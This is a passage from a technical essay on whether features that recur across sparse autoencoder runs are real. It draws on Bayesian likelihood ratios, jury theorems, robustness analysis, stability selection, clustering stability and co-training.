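likelihood ratio = P(agreement | real) / P(agreement | artefact)

The numerator is the probability of the observed agreement if the feature is real, and the denominator is its probability if the feature is an artefact. Bayes' theorem then gives the new odds that the feature is real:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

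The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. If agreement is equally likely whether the claim is true or false, the likelihood ratio is 1, and even close agreement leaves the odds unchanged.

Suppose that 30% of the features in a run are real, so the odds that any one of them is real are 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43. Suppose also that a real feature has an 80% chance of recurring in each further run, and an artefact has a 10% chance. Nobody knows the true figures for a language model. If the runs are independent, the probability that a feature recurs in three further runs is 0.8³ = 0.512 if it is real and 0.1³ = 0.001 if it is an artefact. Recurrence in all three therefore multiplies the odds by 512, to about 219, which raises the probability that the feature is real from 0.3 to about 0.995.

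Multiplying the probabilities in this way assumes conditional independence. For example, an artefact that recurs in one run must be no more likely than other artefacts to recur in the next. (Co-training theory makes a similar assumption about separate views of the same object.) The assumption can fail even if the runs exchange no information, because some artefacts may be much more likely to recur than others.

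Chance agreement is a minor worry because unrelated directions almost never match. An artefact that appears in both runs therefore probably has a common cause.

### Errors that runs share

Experiments with known features have found that SAEs can make shared errors, mistakes that all runs tend to make for a common reason. If 5% of the artefacts are shared errors, and these recur as often as real features, the probability that an artefact recurs in all three runs is 0.05 × 0.512 + 0.95 × 0.001, or about 0.027. The likelihood ratio then falls from 512 to about 19.

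| Further runs, all containing the feature | Ratio, independent runs | Probability that it is real | Ratio, 5% shared errors | Probability that it is real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 0.774 | 5.9 | 0.717 |
| 2 | 64 | 0.965 | 15.4 | 0.869 |
| 3 | 512 | 0.995 | 19.3 | 0.892 |
| 4 | 4,096 | 0.999 | 19.9 | 0.895 |
| Unlimited | no limit | approaches 1 | approaches 20 | approaches 0.896 |

The ceiling of 20 is 1 divided by 5%, the share of artefacts that are shared errors. Each new run removes most of the remaining ordinary artefacts, but it can't separate shared errors from real features. Of the artefacts that recur in all three runs, 96% are shared errors, so a fourth run would remove few of them. If shared errors made up 20% of artefacts, the ceiling would be 5, and the probability could never rise above 0.68. This share matters more than the number of seeds, and comparing seeds can't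 reveal it.

Shared errors might recur more reliably than real features. A very broad pattern in the data can appear in every run, as principal components do, while runs often miss a rare but real feature. If shared errors recurred 95% of the time and real features 80%, the ratio would be 11.7 after three unanimous runs and 3.6 after ten. After twenty it would be 0.64, so unanimous agreement would count slightly against the feature being real.

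The same problem affects the best-known argument for trusting many fallible judges over one, the jury theorem that Nicolas de Condorcet published in 1785. According to *Jury theorems*, Condorcet assumed that voters choose independently and that each has the same probability, above one half, of choosing the correct alternative. Under these assumptions, the majority's chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows. If each juror is right 60% of the time, a majority of 101 jurors is right about 98% of the time.

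Dietrich and List, in *A Model of Jury Decisions Where All Jurors Have the Same Evidence*, point out that real jurors all observe the same body of evidence, so their votes depend on the truth only through that evidence. Suppose the evidence points to the right verdict in 90% of trials, and each juror interprets it correctly 62.5% of the time. A single juror is still right in 60% of trials, as before. But the majority's reliability now levels off at 90%, because in the other 10% of trials the evidence is misleading and a larger jury is more likely to follow it. *Jury theorems* concludes that, under more realistic premises, very large groups are fallible in almost all real applications.

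SAEs trained on the same activations with different seeds are in much the same position as these jurors. Their one advantage is that two SAEs will hardly ever agree by luck, as two jurors choosing between two verdicts often will.

### Robustness and "independent lies"

In philosophy of science, robustness analysis is the search for results that survive a change of method. Much of the debate about it goes back to *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* (Levins, 1966). Every model in that field contains false simplifications, so a result may depend on them rather than on the biology. Levins proposed studying the same problem with several models that simplify in different ways but share a biological assumption. His phrase "our truth is the intersection of independent lies" means that if such models lead to similar results, those results are relatively free of the details of any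 one model.

Levins also gave an example of agreement that did not deserve trust. Two models implied that species with a higher intrinsic rate of increase have smaller average populations. Both did so because, as a side effect of the mathematics, a high rate of increase also makes an overcrowded population crash faster. This may or may not be true of real populations. Adding a term for outside predation to the simpler model could reverse the result.

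*Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination* (Wimsatt, 1981) extended the idea to instruments, experiments and the senses, and treated robustness as a way to tell the real from the illusory. If m independent methods each fail with probability p₀, they all fail together with probability p₀ᵐ, which shrinks quickly as m grows. The 0.1³ in the example above is one such probability. This probability is only the denominator of the likelihood ratio, so it doesn't by itself give the probability that the common result is true.

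Wimsatt warned that the calculation fails when methods only seem independent. His main example was a dispute about group selection, which is natural selection acting between groups of organisms. Nearly all of twelve mathematical models implied that group selection would rarely matter, but the biologist Michael Wade then found strong effects in laboratory populations of flour beetles. Wade re-examined the models and identified five widely shared, biologically unrealistic assumptions, each of which worked against group selection. Every model made at least three of them, and five models made all five. The modellers included both sympathisers and sceptics, so a common wish to reject group selection can't explain the pattern. Wimsatt blamed a common habit of thinking about groups as mere collections of individuals.

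Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober raised a more basic objection in 1993. *Robustness Analysis* (Weisberg, 2005) presents it as three cases. If a scientist knows that at least one of the models is true, anything they all imply must be true. If the scientist knows that all of them are false, or doesn't know whether any is true, their agreement proves nothing. Scientists usually turn to robustness analysis because all their models are idealised, and therefore false, so it seems to fail in the cases where they need it.

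Levins replied in *A Response to Orzack and Sober* (1993) that this treats each model as simply true or false, when most models are partly both. Suppose every model combines a common core C with a variable part V. If C combined with each admissible V implies a result R, then C alone implies R. Whether R is true depends on whether C is true, and Levins agreed that observation has to help settle that.

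If repeated SAE runs differ only in their seed, the seed is V and everything else belongs to C, including the network's activations, the TopK step, the reconstruction loss and the assumption that activations are sums of a few fixed directions. A feature that recurs across enough seeds probably follows from C, but running more seeds won't show whether it comes from the network or from the way TopK SAEs divide up activations.

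Weisberg reaches a similar conclusion from models of predators and prey. In the simplest one, the average number of predators per prey animal is

ρ = rb / m

where r is the growth rate of the prey, m is the death rate of the predators, and b measures how efficiently predators turn captured prey into offspring. A pesticide that harms both species lowers r and raises m, so it shifts the balance towards the prey. With r = 1, m = 0.5 and b = 0.1, for example, ρ is 0.2, and changing r to 0.8 and m to 0.7 reduces it to 0.11. This result survives when modellers add a limit on the prey population or on the predators' appetite. The endless regular cycles of the simplest model do not survive even a small dependence of growth on population density.

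According to Weisberg, such an analysis yields a conditional: if the two populations control each other in this way and nothing else interferes, a pesticide will favour the prey. Robustness analysis identifies this conditional but does not confirm it. Confidence in it comes from earlier evidence that this kind of mathematics can represent real populations, which Weisberg calls "low-level confirmation". The corresponding claim for SAEs would be that if a network's activations are sparse sums of fixed directions, a direction that recurs across runs is probably one of those directions. More runs can strengthen that conditional, but a different kind of evidence is needed to show that activations have this structure.

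Philosophers still disagree about whether agreement between models can confirm anything. *Derivational robustness and indirect confirmation* calls such comparisons non-empirical in the sense that they require no new data. Retraining an SAE on stored activations with a new seed also requires no new data. It can still be useful, because the first run's results may have depended on the seed, but it is more like checking a derivation than repeating an experiment.

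### Which further run would help most?

Orzack and Sober also objected that models with a common assumption cannot be independent. Schupbach, in *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning*, agrees that independence is often missing, but argues that it was the wrong requirement. In 1827, the botanist Robert Brown saw particles from one plant's pollen moving about in water. He saw the same motion with other pollens, which ruled out the first pollen's unusual shape as the cause, and with powdered minerals, which ruled out a vital force in living matter.

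These experiments were far from independent, since they shared most of their apparatus and conditions. They counted as evidence because each could have failed to produce the motion if a particular rival explanation had been true. Schupbach calls a new test "explanatorily discriminating" if the favoured hypothesis would strongly explain the result appearing again and the rival would strongly explain its not appearing. Schupbach shows that when the result does appear, the favoured hypothesis typically becomes more probable. If the two hypotheses cannot both be true, the increase is larger when the rival was initially plausible and had fitted the earlier results well.

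In the running example, the main alternative explanation after three recurrences is a shared error. A fourth recurrence with another seed is weak evidence against it, and raises the probability that the feature is real only from 0.892 to 0.895. Researchers who suspect that the TopK step causes the error could instead train the fourth SAE with an L1 penalty. If they are right, and shared errors now recur only 10% of the time, another recurrence raises the ratio to 154 and the probability to 0.985. This one recurrence raises the probability more than any number of recurrences with new seeds could. That remains true even if the new design makes real features harder to find. If their chance of recurring fell from 0.8 to 0.4, a recurrence would still raise the probability to 0.97.

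It is hard to know what to change. An L1 SAE trained on the same text may repeat any error that comes from the text. Each discriminating run tests only the rival explanations that somebody thought of. Schupbach mentions a case in which biologists found the right thing to vary. Early electron micrographs of bacteria showed a bag-shaped structure, the mesosome. Biologists became convinced that it was an artefact because whether it appeared depended on how the sample had been prepared. More pictures of samples prepared in the same way would not have revealed the error.

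The philosopher Deborah Mayo makes a similar demand without using prior probabilities. Mayo (2024) holds that evidence supports a claim only to the extent that the claim has passed a severe test, one that would probably have revealed a flaw if there were one. Three independent runs are a severe test for ordinary artefacts, because the probability that at least one run would lack such an artefact is 0.999. For a shared error, that probability is only 0.488, the same as for a real feature. Passing the test therefore gives no reason to think that the feature isn't a shared error. More generally, data may align with a hypothesis even though the test it passed was not stringent (Mayo, 2025).

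### Is rewarded agreement circular?

A reward for agreement weakens the test further. Suppose that, with this reward, all the runs agree with probability 0.95 if a feature is real and 0.90 if it is an artefact. Because the runs train together, their agreement is a single outcome, and there is no reason to cube these probabilities. The likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06, so agreement raises the probability that the feature is real only from 0.30 to 0.31.

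Juries have the same problem when jurors copy one another. Suppose that each juror has a 50% chance of copying the foreman's vote, and otherwise decides independently and is right 60% of the time. When the foreman is wrong, every other juror has only a 30% chance of being right, so a large jury will almost certainly be wrong too. A large jury will also almost certainly be right when the foreman is, so a thousand such jurors are together about as reliable as the foreman alone. With jurors this accurate, a jury's chance of being right approaches 100% as it grows only if the chance of copying is below one in six.

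Researchers who train runs to agree and then cite that agreement as evidence are reasoning in a circle if the reward is strong enough to force agreement on any direction. Real features and artefacts then both produce agreement with probability 1, so the likelihood ratio is 1. *Statistical Science and Philosophy of Science* (2014) supports the underlying principle that nobody is taking evidence seriously if a hypothesis's success is predetermined.

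However, agreement may still be informative when runs are rewarded for it. The runs also have to reconstruct the activations, so a run will adopt another's direction only if the reward outweighs any extra reconstruction error. This extra error may be larger for artefacts. An artefact might be a direction that happens to work well alongside one run's other latents, and a run with different latents would reconstruct the activations less accurately if it adopted that direction. A real direction should fit more easily into any dictionary that describes the same data. If so, a moderate reward would make runs agree on real features more often than on artefacts, and their agreement would be some evidence that a feature is real.

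When the reward for agreement is strong, almost all the evidence about whether a feature is real comes from how much extra reconstruction error the agreement required. Suppose that researchers measure this extra error and find that it is low for 80% of the real features on which the runs agree, but for only 20% of the artefacts on which they agree. Low extra error then has a likelihood ratio of 4. Combined with the likelihood ratio of 1.06 from the agreement itself, it raises the probability that the feature is real from 0.30 to 0.64. A researcher who reports only the agreement therefore omits most of the evidence.

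Someone therefore has to measure how much reconstruction error agreement adds for each feature, using data with known features, to find out whether the amount differs between real features and artefacts. The reconstruction losses that Marks and colleagues published for MFR don't show this, because each covers a whole SAE. Even a careful measurement would miss two kinds of mistake. Agreeing on a mistake adds no error if every run would have learned it anyway. Moving all the runs to the wrong dictionary also adds no error in the end if two complete dictionaries tie, as P and Q did in the previous section. The measurement can expose artefacts that suit one run but raise the error of the others, but it is not a general test of whether features are real.

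### Better features and better evidence

Rewarding agreement might still be a good way to find features. Students who work through a problem together may get it right more often than students who work alone. But for a teacher without the answer key, matching answers from students who worked together are weaker evidence that the answer is right than matching answers from students who never spoke.

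In the running example, 30% of features are real before any comparison, and a better method raises that share. If a reward raised it to 50%, a feature on which the runs agreed would have a 0.51 probability of being real, up from 0.31. That would be a worthwhile improvement, but agreement would contribute only 0.01 of the 0.51. The rest would come from the higher share, and researchers would need evidence other than agreement to know that the share had risen.

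Restrictions can also increase agreement while making it weaker evidence, even though the runs never interact. Suppose that a restriction raises a real feature's chance of recurring from 0.8 to 0.95, and an artefact's from 0.1 to 0.4, while the share of real features stays at 30%. The average feature now recurs in 57% of other runs, up from 31%, so the method appears much more stable. But the likelihood ratio for three recurrences falls from 512 to 13, and the probability that a feature with three recurrences is real falls from 0.995 to 0.85. A stability score doesn't show this loss, because it averages real features and artefacts together.

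Researchers who reward SAEs for agreeing can train several separate groups and still measure some agreement that the reward did not train. SAEs influence one another only within their group, so a feature that recurs in a second group was not rewarded for matching the first. Each group counts as one run, so four groups of five SAEs provide the original run and three further runs, not nineteen. An error common to all four groups remains as hard to detect as before.

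## What does stability selection guarantee?

Stability selection is a statistical method that uses recurrence across repeated analyses to set an upper limit on the expected number of mistakes. A similar limit for SAE features would be valuable, because researchers now guess how often artefacts recur. But the limit holds only under conditions that comparisons between SAEs rarely meet, and even in statistics it covers fewer kinds of mistake than one might expect.

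### Selecting variables with the lasso

Variable selection starts with a response and a list of p candidate variables that might help predict it. The aim is to keep the signal variables, which have a real effect in the model, and leave out the noise variables, whose true coefficients are zero. *Stability Selection* (Meinshausen and Bühlmann, 2008) analyses one dataset in which the response is the rate at which a bacterium produces vitamin B2, and the candidates are the activity levels of 4,088 genes. With only 115 samples, many different combinations of genes could fit the data perfectly.

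The lasso is a form of regression that copes with this by choosing the coefficients β that minimise

‖Y − Xβ‖² + λ Σ|βₖ|

where Y holds the responses and X the values of the candidates. The second term is an L1 penalty like the one in older SAEs. It sets many coefficients to exactly zero, and the lasso "selects" the variables that remain. A larger λ leaves fewer of them.

The right λ is hard to find. Meinshausen and Bühlmann shuffled the values of all but six genes across the samples, which destroyed any link between those genes and vitamin production. They then chose λ by cross-validation, which picks the value that gives the best predictions on held-out samples. The resulting model included 14 of the shuffled genes.

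Stability selection runs the lasso many times instead:

1. Draw a random half of the samples.
2. Run the lasso on that half and record which variables it selects.
3. Repeat this about 100 times with new random halves.
4. Keep each variable whose selection frequency reaches a threshold π, such as 0.9.

On the gene data, the first four variables to stand out were all genes that Meinshausen and Bühlmann had not shuffled.

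### The bound and its proof

Let V be the number of noise variables that the method keeps, and q the average number of variables that the lasso selects from one half-sample. Meinshausen and Bühlmann prove that the expected value of V satisfies

E(V) ≤ q² / ((2π − 1)p)

With p = 1,000 candidates, q = 30 and π = 0.9, the bound is 900/(0.8 × 1,000), or 1.125, so the method keeps at most about one noise variable on average.

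The bound requires two assumptions besides independent samples. The noise variables must be exchangeable, which means that swapping their labels would not change the probabilities of selecting them. The lasso must also do no worse than random guessing at favouring signal over noise. The proof, with the numbers from the example, goes as follows:

1. Exchangeable noise variables all have the same chance of selection from a half-sample. Since the lasso does no worse than guessing, this chance is at most q/p, or 3%.
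2. Two halves with no samples in common are independent. The chance that the lasso selects a given noise variable from both is therefore at most 0.03², or 0.0009.
3. A variable with a selection frequency of 90% is missing from 10% of half-samples. In a random split of the data, it is missing from the first half 10% of the time and from the second half 10% of the time, so it appears in both at least 80% of the time. This is the 2π − 1 in the formula.
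4. For a noise variable, the share of splits in which it appears in both halves averages at most 0.0009 across possible datasets. It can therefore reach 0.8 in at most 0.0009/0.8 of them, or about 0.11%.
5. There are at most 1,000 noise variables, so the expected number that the method keeps is at most 1.125.

A hundred half-samples overlap heavily, so the proof multiplies the 3% by itself only once. In this proof, they therefore provide no more protection than two independent runs. The proof also requires each subsample to contain half the data. According to *Controlling false discoveries in high-dimensional situations* (2014), larger subsamples would need a different bound.

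Selecting fewer variables on each half-sample lowers the bound more than raising the threshold does. Requiring a variable to be selected in every half-sample lowers the bound only from 1.125 to 0.9, while halving q to 15 lowers it to 0.28. The bound limits the expected number of false selections, not their share of all selections. One expected mistake is tolerable if the method keeps twenty variables but serious if it keeps only two.

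Meinshausen and Bühlmann concede that exchangeability may fail in real data. To see how much this matters, they took the candidate variables from two real genetic datasets and simulated responses, so that they knew which variables mattered. Over 72 settings with 20 repetitions each, false selections stayed close to the intended level. (They give that level as 2.5, though their formula yields 4 for the settings they describe.)

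### A guarantee about recurrence

Shah and Samworth (2011), in *Variable selection with error control*, removed both assumptions. They draw the half-samples in complementary pairs, so the two halves in each pair never overlap. Their bound holds for any selection method and any number of pairs, even one, but it uses a different definition of an error.

An error now means a variable that the method keeps despite its low probability of being selected from a half-sample of fresh data. In the example, "low" can mean at most 3%, the average for all candidates. Shah and Samworth prove that the expected number of errors is at most 0.03/0.8, or 3.75%, of the number of variables that the lasso selects from a single half-sample. The lasso selects 30 in all, so the limit is again 1.125.

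Shah and Samworth's definition of an error doesn't depend on whether a variable has a real effect. Keeping a noise variable isn't an error if the lasso selects it 95% of the time, but keeping a signal variable is an error if the lasso selects it only 2% of the time. They chose this definition deliberately, arguing that a method built on the lasso can only be expected to find what the lasso selects with high probability, and that a precise definition of signal and noise doesn't help explain how the method behaves.

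Without the original assumptions, stability selection guarantees something only about how often variables recur. To conclude that the recurring variables are real, researchers must also know how likely noise variables are to recur, which is the denominator of the likelihood ratio in the previous section. Exchangeability is one way to establish that noise variables rarely recur, but Faletto and Bien (2022) point out in *Cluster Stability Selection* that a weaker condition is enough: no noise variable may have a selection probability above the average, q/p.

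Shah and Samworth also tightened the bound. For each low-probability variable, they consider the share of pairs in which both halves select it. If the distribution of this share has a single peak, their formula for 50 pairs lowers the example's bound from 1.125 to about 0.39. A stronger assumption about the distribution's shape lowers the bound further, which allows a less strict threshold. In a study of 1,908 genes in 62 samples of colon tissue, they set the limit on expected errors at 0.1. With q = 8, they kept an average of 0.5 genes using the original bound and 2.3 using the tightest new one. The tighter bounds let researchers keep more variables, but they still count only rarely recurring variables as errors.

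### Split votes and stable impostors

Some noise variables are selected consistently. Meinshausen and Bühlmann give an example with 200 variables, where only the first two affect the response and the third is correlated with both. When each of those correlations exceeds 0.5, the lasso always includes the third variable, because it can partly replace the other two. No threshold removes a variable that is selected 100% of the time. The original bound doesn't apply here, since this variable is far more likely to be selected than the other noise variables.

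Their remedy is to perturb the lasso as well as the data. The "randomised lasso" multiplies each variable's penalty by a random factor that changes from run to run. Under many of these random penalties, the third variable loses its advantage, and its selection frequency drops well below that of the two real ones. In the vitamin data, this change raised the number of real genes that stood out from four to six, and all six stood out before any shuffled gene. Changing the penalty exposed the mistaken selection of the third variable, which more half-samples would have repeated, as Schupbach's argument would suggest.

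The randomised lasso can't identify a cause that is missing from the list of candidate variables. Suppose a researcher wants to predict storms and has a barometer reading but no direct measurement of air pressure. The lasso will select the reading in every half-sample because it predicts storms, even though moving the needle by hand would not change the weather. This selection doesn't count as an error under the bound, because the reading's coefficient in the best predictive model isn't zero. An SAE feature could recur for the same reason if it is correlated with a variable that the network uses but isn't that variable.

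Having several barometers creates the opposite problem. Because one is enough for prediction, the lasso selects whichever fits a given half-sample best. Faletto and Bien call this vote-splitting. They prove that, under suitable conditions, when two proxies for an unmeasured cause are equally good, each proxy's selection frequency approaches 50% as the data grow, while that of a weaker signal variable approaches 100%. In a simulation with ten such proxies, ten weak signals and 80 noise variables, many of the weak signals were selected more often than the proxies, even though any one proxy would have predicted the response better.

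They solve this by counting votes for groups. If the lasso selects a different barometer each time, each one has a low selection frequency, but the group has a frequency of 100%. The same bounds then apply to groups instead of variables, but researchers have to supply the groups. SAE features may split votes in a similar way within the recurring regions that Gerasimov and colleagues found.

### Stable clusters in data without clusters

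In variable selection, the chosen variables must predict a response. SAEs have no such response, and neither does clustering, which divides data points into groups without a known right answer. *Clustering stability* (von Luxburg, 2010) reviews a popular way to choose the number of clusters, which is to try several numbers and keep the one that gives the most stable results. The argument is that if the number is too high, the algorithm has to split a real cluster, and how it does so will vary from sample to sample. If the number is too low, the algorithm will merge different clusters each time.

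Ben-David, von Luxburg and Pál (2006) showed in *A Sober Look at Clustering Stability* that this argument fails for large samples. They measure the disagreement between two clusterings as the probability that one puts a random pair of points together while the other separates them. They call an algorithm stable if the expected disagreement between runs on two independent samples shrinks to zero as the samples grow. They prove that if a single clustering minimises an algorithm's objective on the whole population, and the algorithm reliably approaches that minimum, then the algorithm is stable. With enough data, every run ends up close to that clustering, and therefore close to the other runs.

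The proof does not require the clustering to be correct. For example, points spread evenly between 0 and 1 form no clusters. The k-means algorithm places k centres to minimise the average squared distance from each point to its nearest centre. The unique best solution here cuts the interval into k equal pieces, so k-means is stable for any k.

Their most telling example has two clusters, with half the points spread evenly between 0 and 4 and the other half between 12 and 16. K-means must split one of them to find three clusters. Splitting either gives an average squared error of 0.833, so different samples lead to different answers, and this instability correctly indicates that three is the wrong number. If 1% of all points move from the left cluster to the right, splitting the right cluster gives an error of 0.823 and splitting the left gives 0.843. With enough data, k-means will then always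 split the right cluster, so the three-cluster result is stable even though the data still contain only two clusters.

Ben-David and colleagues conclude that stability depends on whether the objective has one best solution or several tied ones. They expect few real datasets to be symmetrical enough for exact ties. Their conclusion is a reason for caution about the restrictions in the second section, many of which break ties between dictionaries. If a penalty makes dictionary P score slightly better on the objective than dictionary Q, runs that optimise well will agree on P, even if Q contains the true features.

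An SAE version of the theorem appeared in October 2026. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compare an SAE trained on a full dataset with one trained on a random fraction of it. They prove that the two dictionaries converge as the dataset grows if four conditions hold:

- Both SAEs have the same design and objective.
- The loss on each set of data approaches the loss on the whole population.
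- Training approaches the lowest possible loss.
- All the dictionaries that minimise the population loss are the same, apart from the order of their latents.

The fourth condition assumes that there is one best dictionary. As in clustering, it doesn't require that dictionary to match the ground truth.

All of this assumes unlimited data. With limited data, runs also differ because their samples differ, and that instability could carry some information about the clusters. But Ben-David and von Luxburg (2008) found that no general guarantee can link the stability seen in a finite sample to the true stability without strong assumptions about the data.

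The same problem arises in medicine, where researchers use consensus clustering to look for subtypes of a disease. They cluster many random subsets of patients and record how often each pair ends up in the same cluster. If most pairs are nearly always together or nearly always apart, the clusters look stable.

Simulations from 2014 show that groups can look stable even when the data contain no real clusters. One dataset had about 300 simulated patients spread over a disc, with no gaps or dense regions. Across 250 runs of k-means, each on a random 80% of the patients, the groups looked stable, especially with two to four clusters. A square of 100 patients gave its clearest result with four clusters, probably because each corner anchored one. Another dataset had no clusters but copied the correlations between genes in a real study of brain tumours. It produced four groups as sharply separated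 as the tumour's four published subtypes.

*M3C* (John, Watson and colleagues, 2020) turned this comparison into a test. It simulates datasets that have the same correlations between genes as the real data but only one cluster, and measures how stable clustering is in them. The real data count as evidence of clusters only if their clustering is more stable than in nearly all the simulations. The paper applied the test to seven published datasets. The brain tumour data passed, with four clusters and a p-value of 0.0006. Data from a lupus study and a breast cancer study, which had each reported seven subtypes, did not pass. Their lowest p-values for any number of clusters were 0.15 and 0.27. Data with only one cluster could easily have looked as stable, though this doesn't prove that the subtypes are false.

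SAE studies have used a weaker comparison. Lim and colleagues randomly rotated a dictionary and showed that the matches between features were not due to chance. The equivalent of John and colleagues' test would be to train several SAEs on simulated activations with realistic correlations but no sparse features, and count how often the same latents recur.

### What an error bound for SAE features would need

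Stability selection gives every run different data, while most seed comparisons reuse the same data. Researchers can easily fix this because text is plentiful. They would need to give each run separate documents, not just separate tokens, since tokens from the same document aren't independent.

The amount of data also affects how many features recur. Ghosh and colleagues trained SAEs on between 5 million and 50 million tokens and compared each with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. For one kind of SAE on Gemma-2-2B, 2% of features had a strict match in the reference at 5 million tokens and 29% at 50 million. Reconstruction was already close to the reference on the smaller datasets. Splitting a modest dataset in half could therefore make real features look unstable, even when the SAEs trained on the two halves reconstruct well.

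A harder obstacle is that an SAE has no fixed list of candidates. The lasso chooses from the same p variables each time, so it is obvious when two runs have selected the same one. An SAE learns its directions from scratch in each run, so researchers have to match them up afterwards, and there is no value of p to put in the formula.

The latents of a single run could serve as the list of candidates, and another run would "select" each latent it matches. In Paulo and Belrose's main experiment, that would give 32,768 candidates, of which a second run selects about 42%, or 13,800. Even if every assumption held, the bound at π = 0.9 would be about 7,200 false features. The bound is this loose because the formula works well only when each run selects a small fraction of the candidates.

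Features proposed by a machine can form a fixed list if each one is an explicit calculation. In *SeqMaestro*, Saveliev, Kacprzyk and colleagues (2026) had language models propose properties of DNA sequences that might predict a biological outcome, such as the density of CpG sites, places where the base C is followed by G. Anyone can compute this density for any sequence, so it is clear whether two half-samples selected the same feature. In one of their studies, measures of CpG density were selected in all 100 half-samples. Saveliev and colleagues also tested whether each feature was associated with the outcome by itself, and whether removing it made the model less accurate.

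Rewarding runs for agreement invalidates the bound at a different point in the proof. *2D Stability Selection* (2026) gives a version of the theorem in which the selector may use only the half-sample it is given, and its settings must be fixed in advance or computed from that half. Step 2 of the proof depends on keeping the two halves separate in this way. If the run on one half copied the run on the other, the chance that both select a given noise variable would be 3% instead of 0.09%. The bound would rise from 1.125 to 37.5, which is more than the 30 variables that a single run selects, so it would guarantee nothing.

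Researchers could still reward agreement within a group of SAEs. Shah and Samworth's bound holds for any selection method, so a group trained with MFR could act as one selector, provided that its training uses neither the other half of the data nor the groups trained on that half.

The exchangeability assumption would also need a replacement. Lim and colleagues found that six statistics from a single run, including how crowded a feature's neighbourhood in the dictionary is, predict whether the feature will recur. Given one stable and one unstable feature, the prediction ranks the stable one higher 87% of the time, compared with 61% for firing frequency alone. These figures cover both real features and artefacts, so they don't show that artefacts differ from one another in this way, but they make it hard to assume that all artefacts are equally likely to recur.

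A usable bound could instead rest on a ceiling, ε, for the chance that any false candidate is selected from one half of the data. Steps 2 to 5 of the proof would then give

E(V) ≤ pε² / (2π − 1)

Researchers could train one SAE on separate text, freeze its 32,768 latents as the candidates, and look for them in SAEs trained on new, non-overlapping halves. At π = 0.9, a ceiling of 3% would limit the expected number of false features to 37, a ceiling of 10% to 410, and a ceiling of 50% to 10,240. Any low ceiling would be hard to justify, because a single error that recurs in most runs would violate it. Researchers can measure how often artefacts recur in synthetic data, but they would have to argue that artefacts in a language model behave similarly. They would also have to define a false candidate, for example as one the network doesn't use.

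The most direct attempt to control errors among SAE features avoids several of these problems by studying only one SAE. In *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, Enkhbayar (2025) tested which of the 512 most active latents of an SAE for Pythia-70M help to predict whether a film review is positive. He gave each latent a "knockoff", an artificial variable with the same pattern of correlations but no information about the reviews. He then trained a lasso-type classifier on both, and a latent scored well if the classifier gave it more weight than its knockoff.

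The knockoffs show how often a useless variable would score well by chance. Enkhbayar set the threshold so that false discoveries should make up at most 10% of the selected latents on average, and 129 latents passed. This means at most 11 knockoffs can have outscored their latents by the same margin, since (1 + 11)/129 is just under 0.1 and a twelfth would push it over. The guarantee assumes that Enkhbayar modelled the distribution of the latents correctly, but the model was a Gaussian (a bell curve), which poorly describes variables that are usually zero.

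In this test, a false discovery is a latent with no link to the sentiment of film reviews, so the test can't establish Enkhbayar's conclusion that about 75% of the latents "represent noise or spurious correlations". A latent that accurately tracks French text would probably fail, even if the network uses it constantly. A latent could also pass if it is only correlated with the variable the network uses.

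## When does training for agreement improve accuracy?

If one run can copy another, the error bound of stability selection no longer holds. Yet some methods make models more accurate by training them to agree, even on unlabelled data. The best understood is co-training, which Marks and colleagues cite as a precursor of MFR. Theorems about co-training specify when rewarding agreement is safe, but they depend on a condition that SAEs trained on the same activations don't meet.

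### Co-training on web pages

In *Combining Labeled and Unlabeled Data with Co-Training*, Blum and Mitchell (1998) wanted a program to recognise the home pages of university courses. Labelling pages by hand is expensive, but unlabelled pages are plentiful. Each page has two separate sets of information, or views: the words on the page and the words in the links that point to it. Either view can identify a course home page. For example, the word "handouts" on the page is a clue, and so is a link with the words "my class".

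They used 1,051 pages from the computer science departments of four universities, 22% of which were course home pages. In each experiment they set aside 263 pages as a test and gave the algorithm the labels of only 12 others, three course pages and nine that were not. The algorithm then worked as follows:

1. Train one classifier on the page words of the labelled pages and another on their link words. Both classifiers used naive Bayes, a simple method that treats each word as a separate piece of evidence.
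2. Draw a pool of 75 unlabelled pages.
3. From this pool, let each classifier label the one page that it rates most likely to be a course page and the three that it rates least likely.
4. Add these pages and their new labels to the labelled set.
5. Refill the pool and repeat, 30 times in all.

This adds as many as 240 machine-labelled pages to the original 12. Both classifiers train on all of them, so each learns from the other's labels. If the words in links to a page show that it is clearly a course page, the page classifier gets a new example of how course pages are worded. The error rates, averaged over five random splits of the data, were as follows.

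| Training | Page words | Link words | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 labelled pages only | 12.9% | 12.4% | 11.1% |
| Co-training | 6.2% | 11.6% | 5.0% |

Co-training halved the error of the page classifier but barely helped the link classifier, perhaps because links contain so few words. The experiment used one small dataset and looked for only one kind of page, so it shows that co-training can improve accuracy but not how often it will.

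Blum and Mitchell's theory assumes that each view is sufficient, meaning that either one alone determines the correct label. It also assumes that the views are conditionally independent given the label. Among course pages, for instance, those with the word "handouts" must be no more likely than the others to have links with the words "my class".

When the link classifier mislabels some course pages, independence guarantees that the words on those pages are a random sample of the words on course pages. The page classifier can average out this random noise in its labels if it has enough pages. If the mistakes were concentrated on pages with the word "seminar", it would learn to repeat them. Blum and Mitchell prove that, under both assumptions, a predictor only slightly better than chance is enough to learn an accurate classifier from unlabelled data, provided that the classifier can tolerate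 random noise.

Blum and Mitchell also point out that the independence assumption is strong. If it holds, there are only four ways to label the pages so that the two views never conflict: the correct labelling, its exact reverse, labelling every page a course page, and labelling none a course page. Unlabelled data would then almost determine the correct labelling, which they treat as a reason to doubt that real web pages satisfy the assumption.

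### What disagreement reveals about error

A simple case shows why agreement between independent views is informative. Two classifiers sort examples into two classes. Each is wrong with probability e, and their mistakes are independent. They disagree whenever exactly one of them is wrong, so

disagreement = e(1 − e) + (1 − e)e = 2e(1 − e)

If they disagree on 18% of examples, e must be either 10% or 90%, since 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. A few labelled examples are enough to tell which. If e is 10% and training then reduces the disagreement to 2%, the error has fallen to about 1%. Measuring this drop requires no further labels.

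The calculation changes if the mistakes are correlated. With a correlation of r between them, the formula becomes

disagreement = 2e(1 − e)(1 − r)

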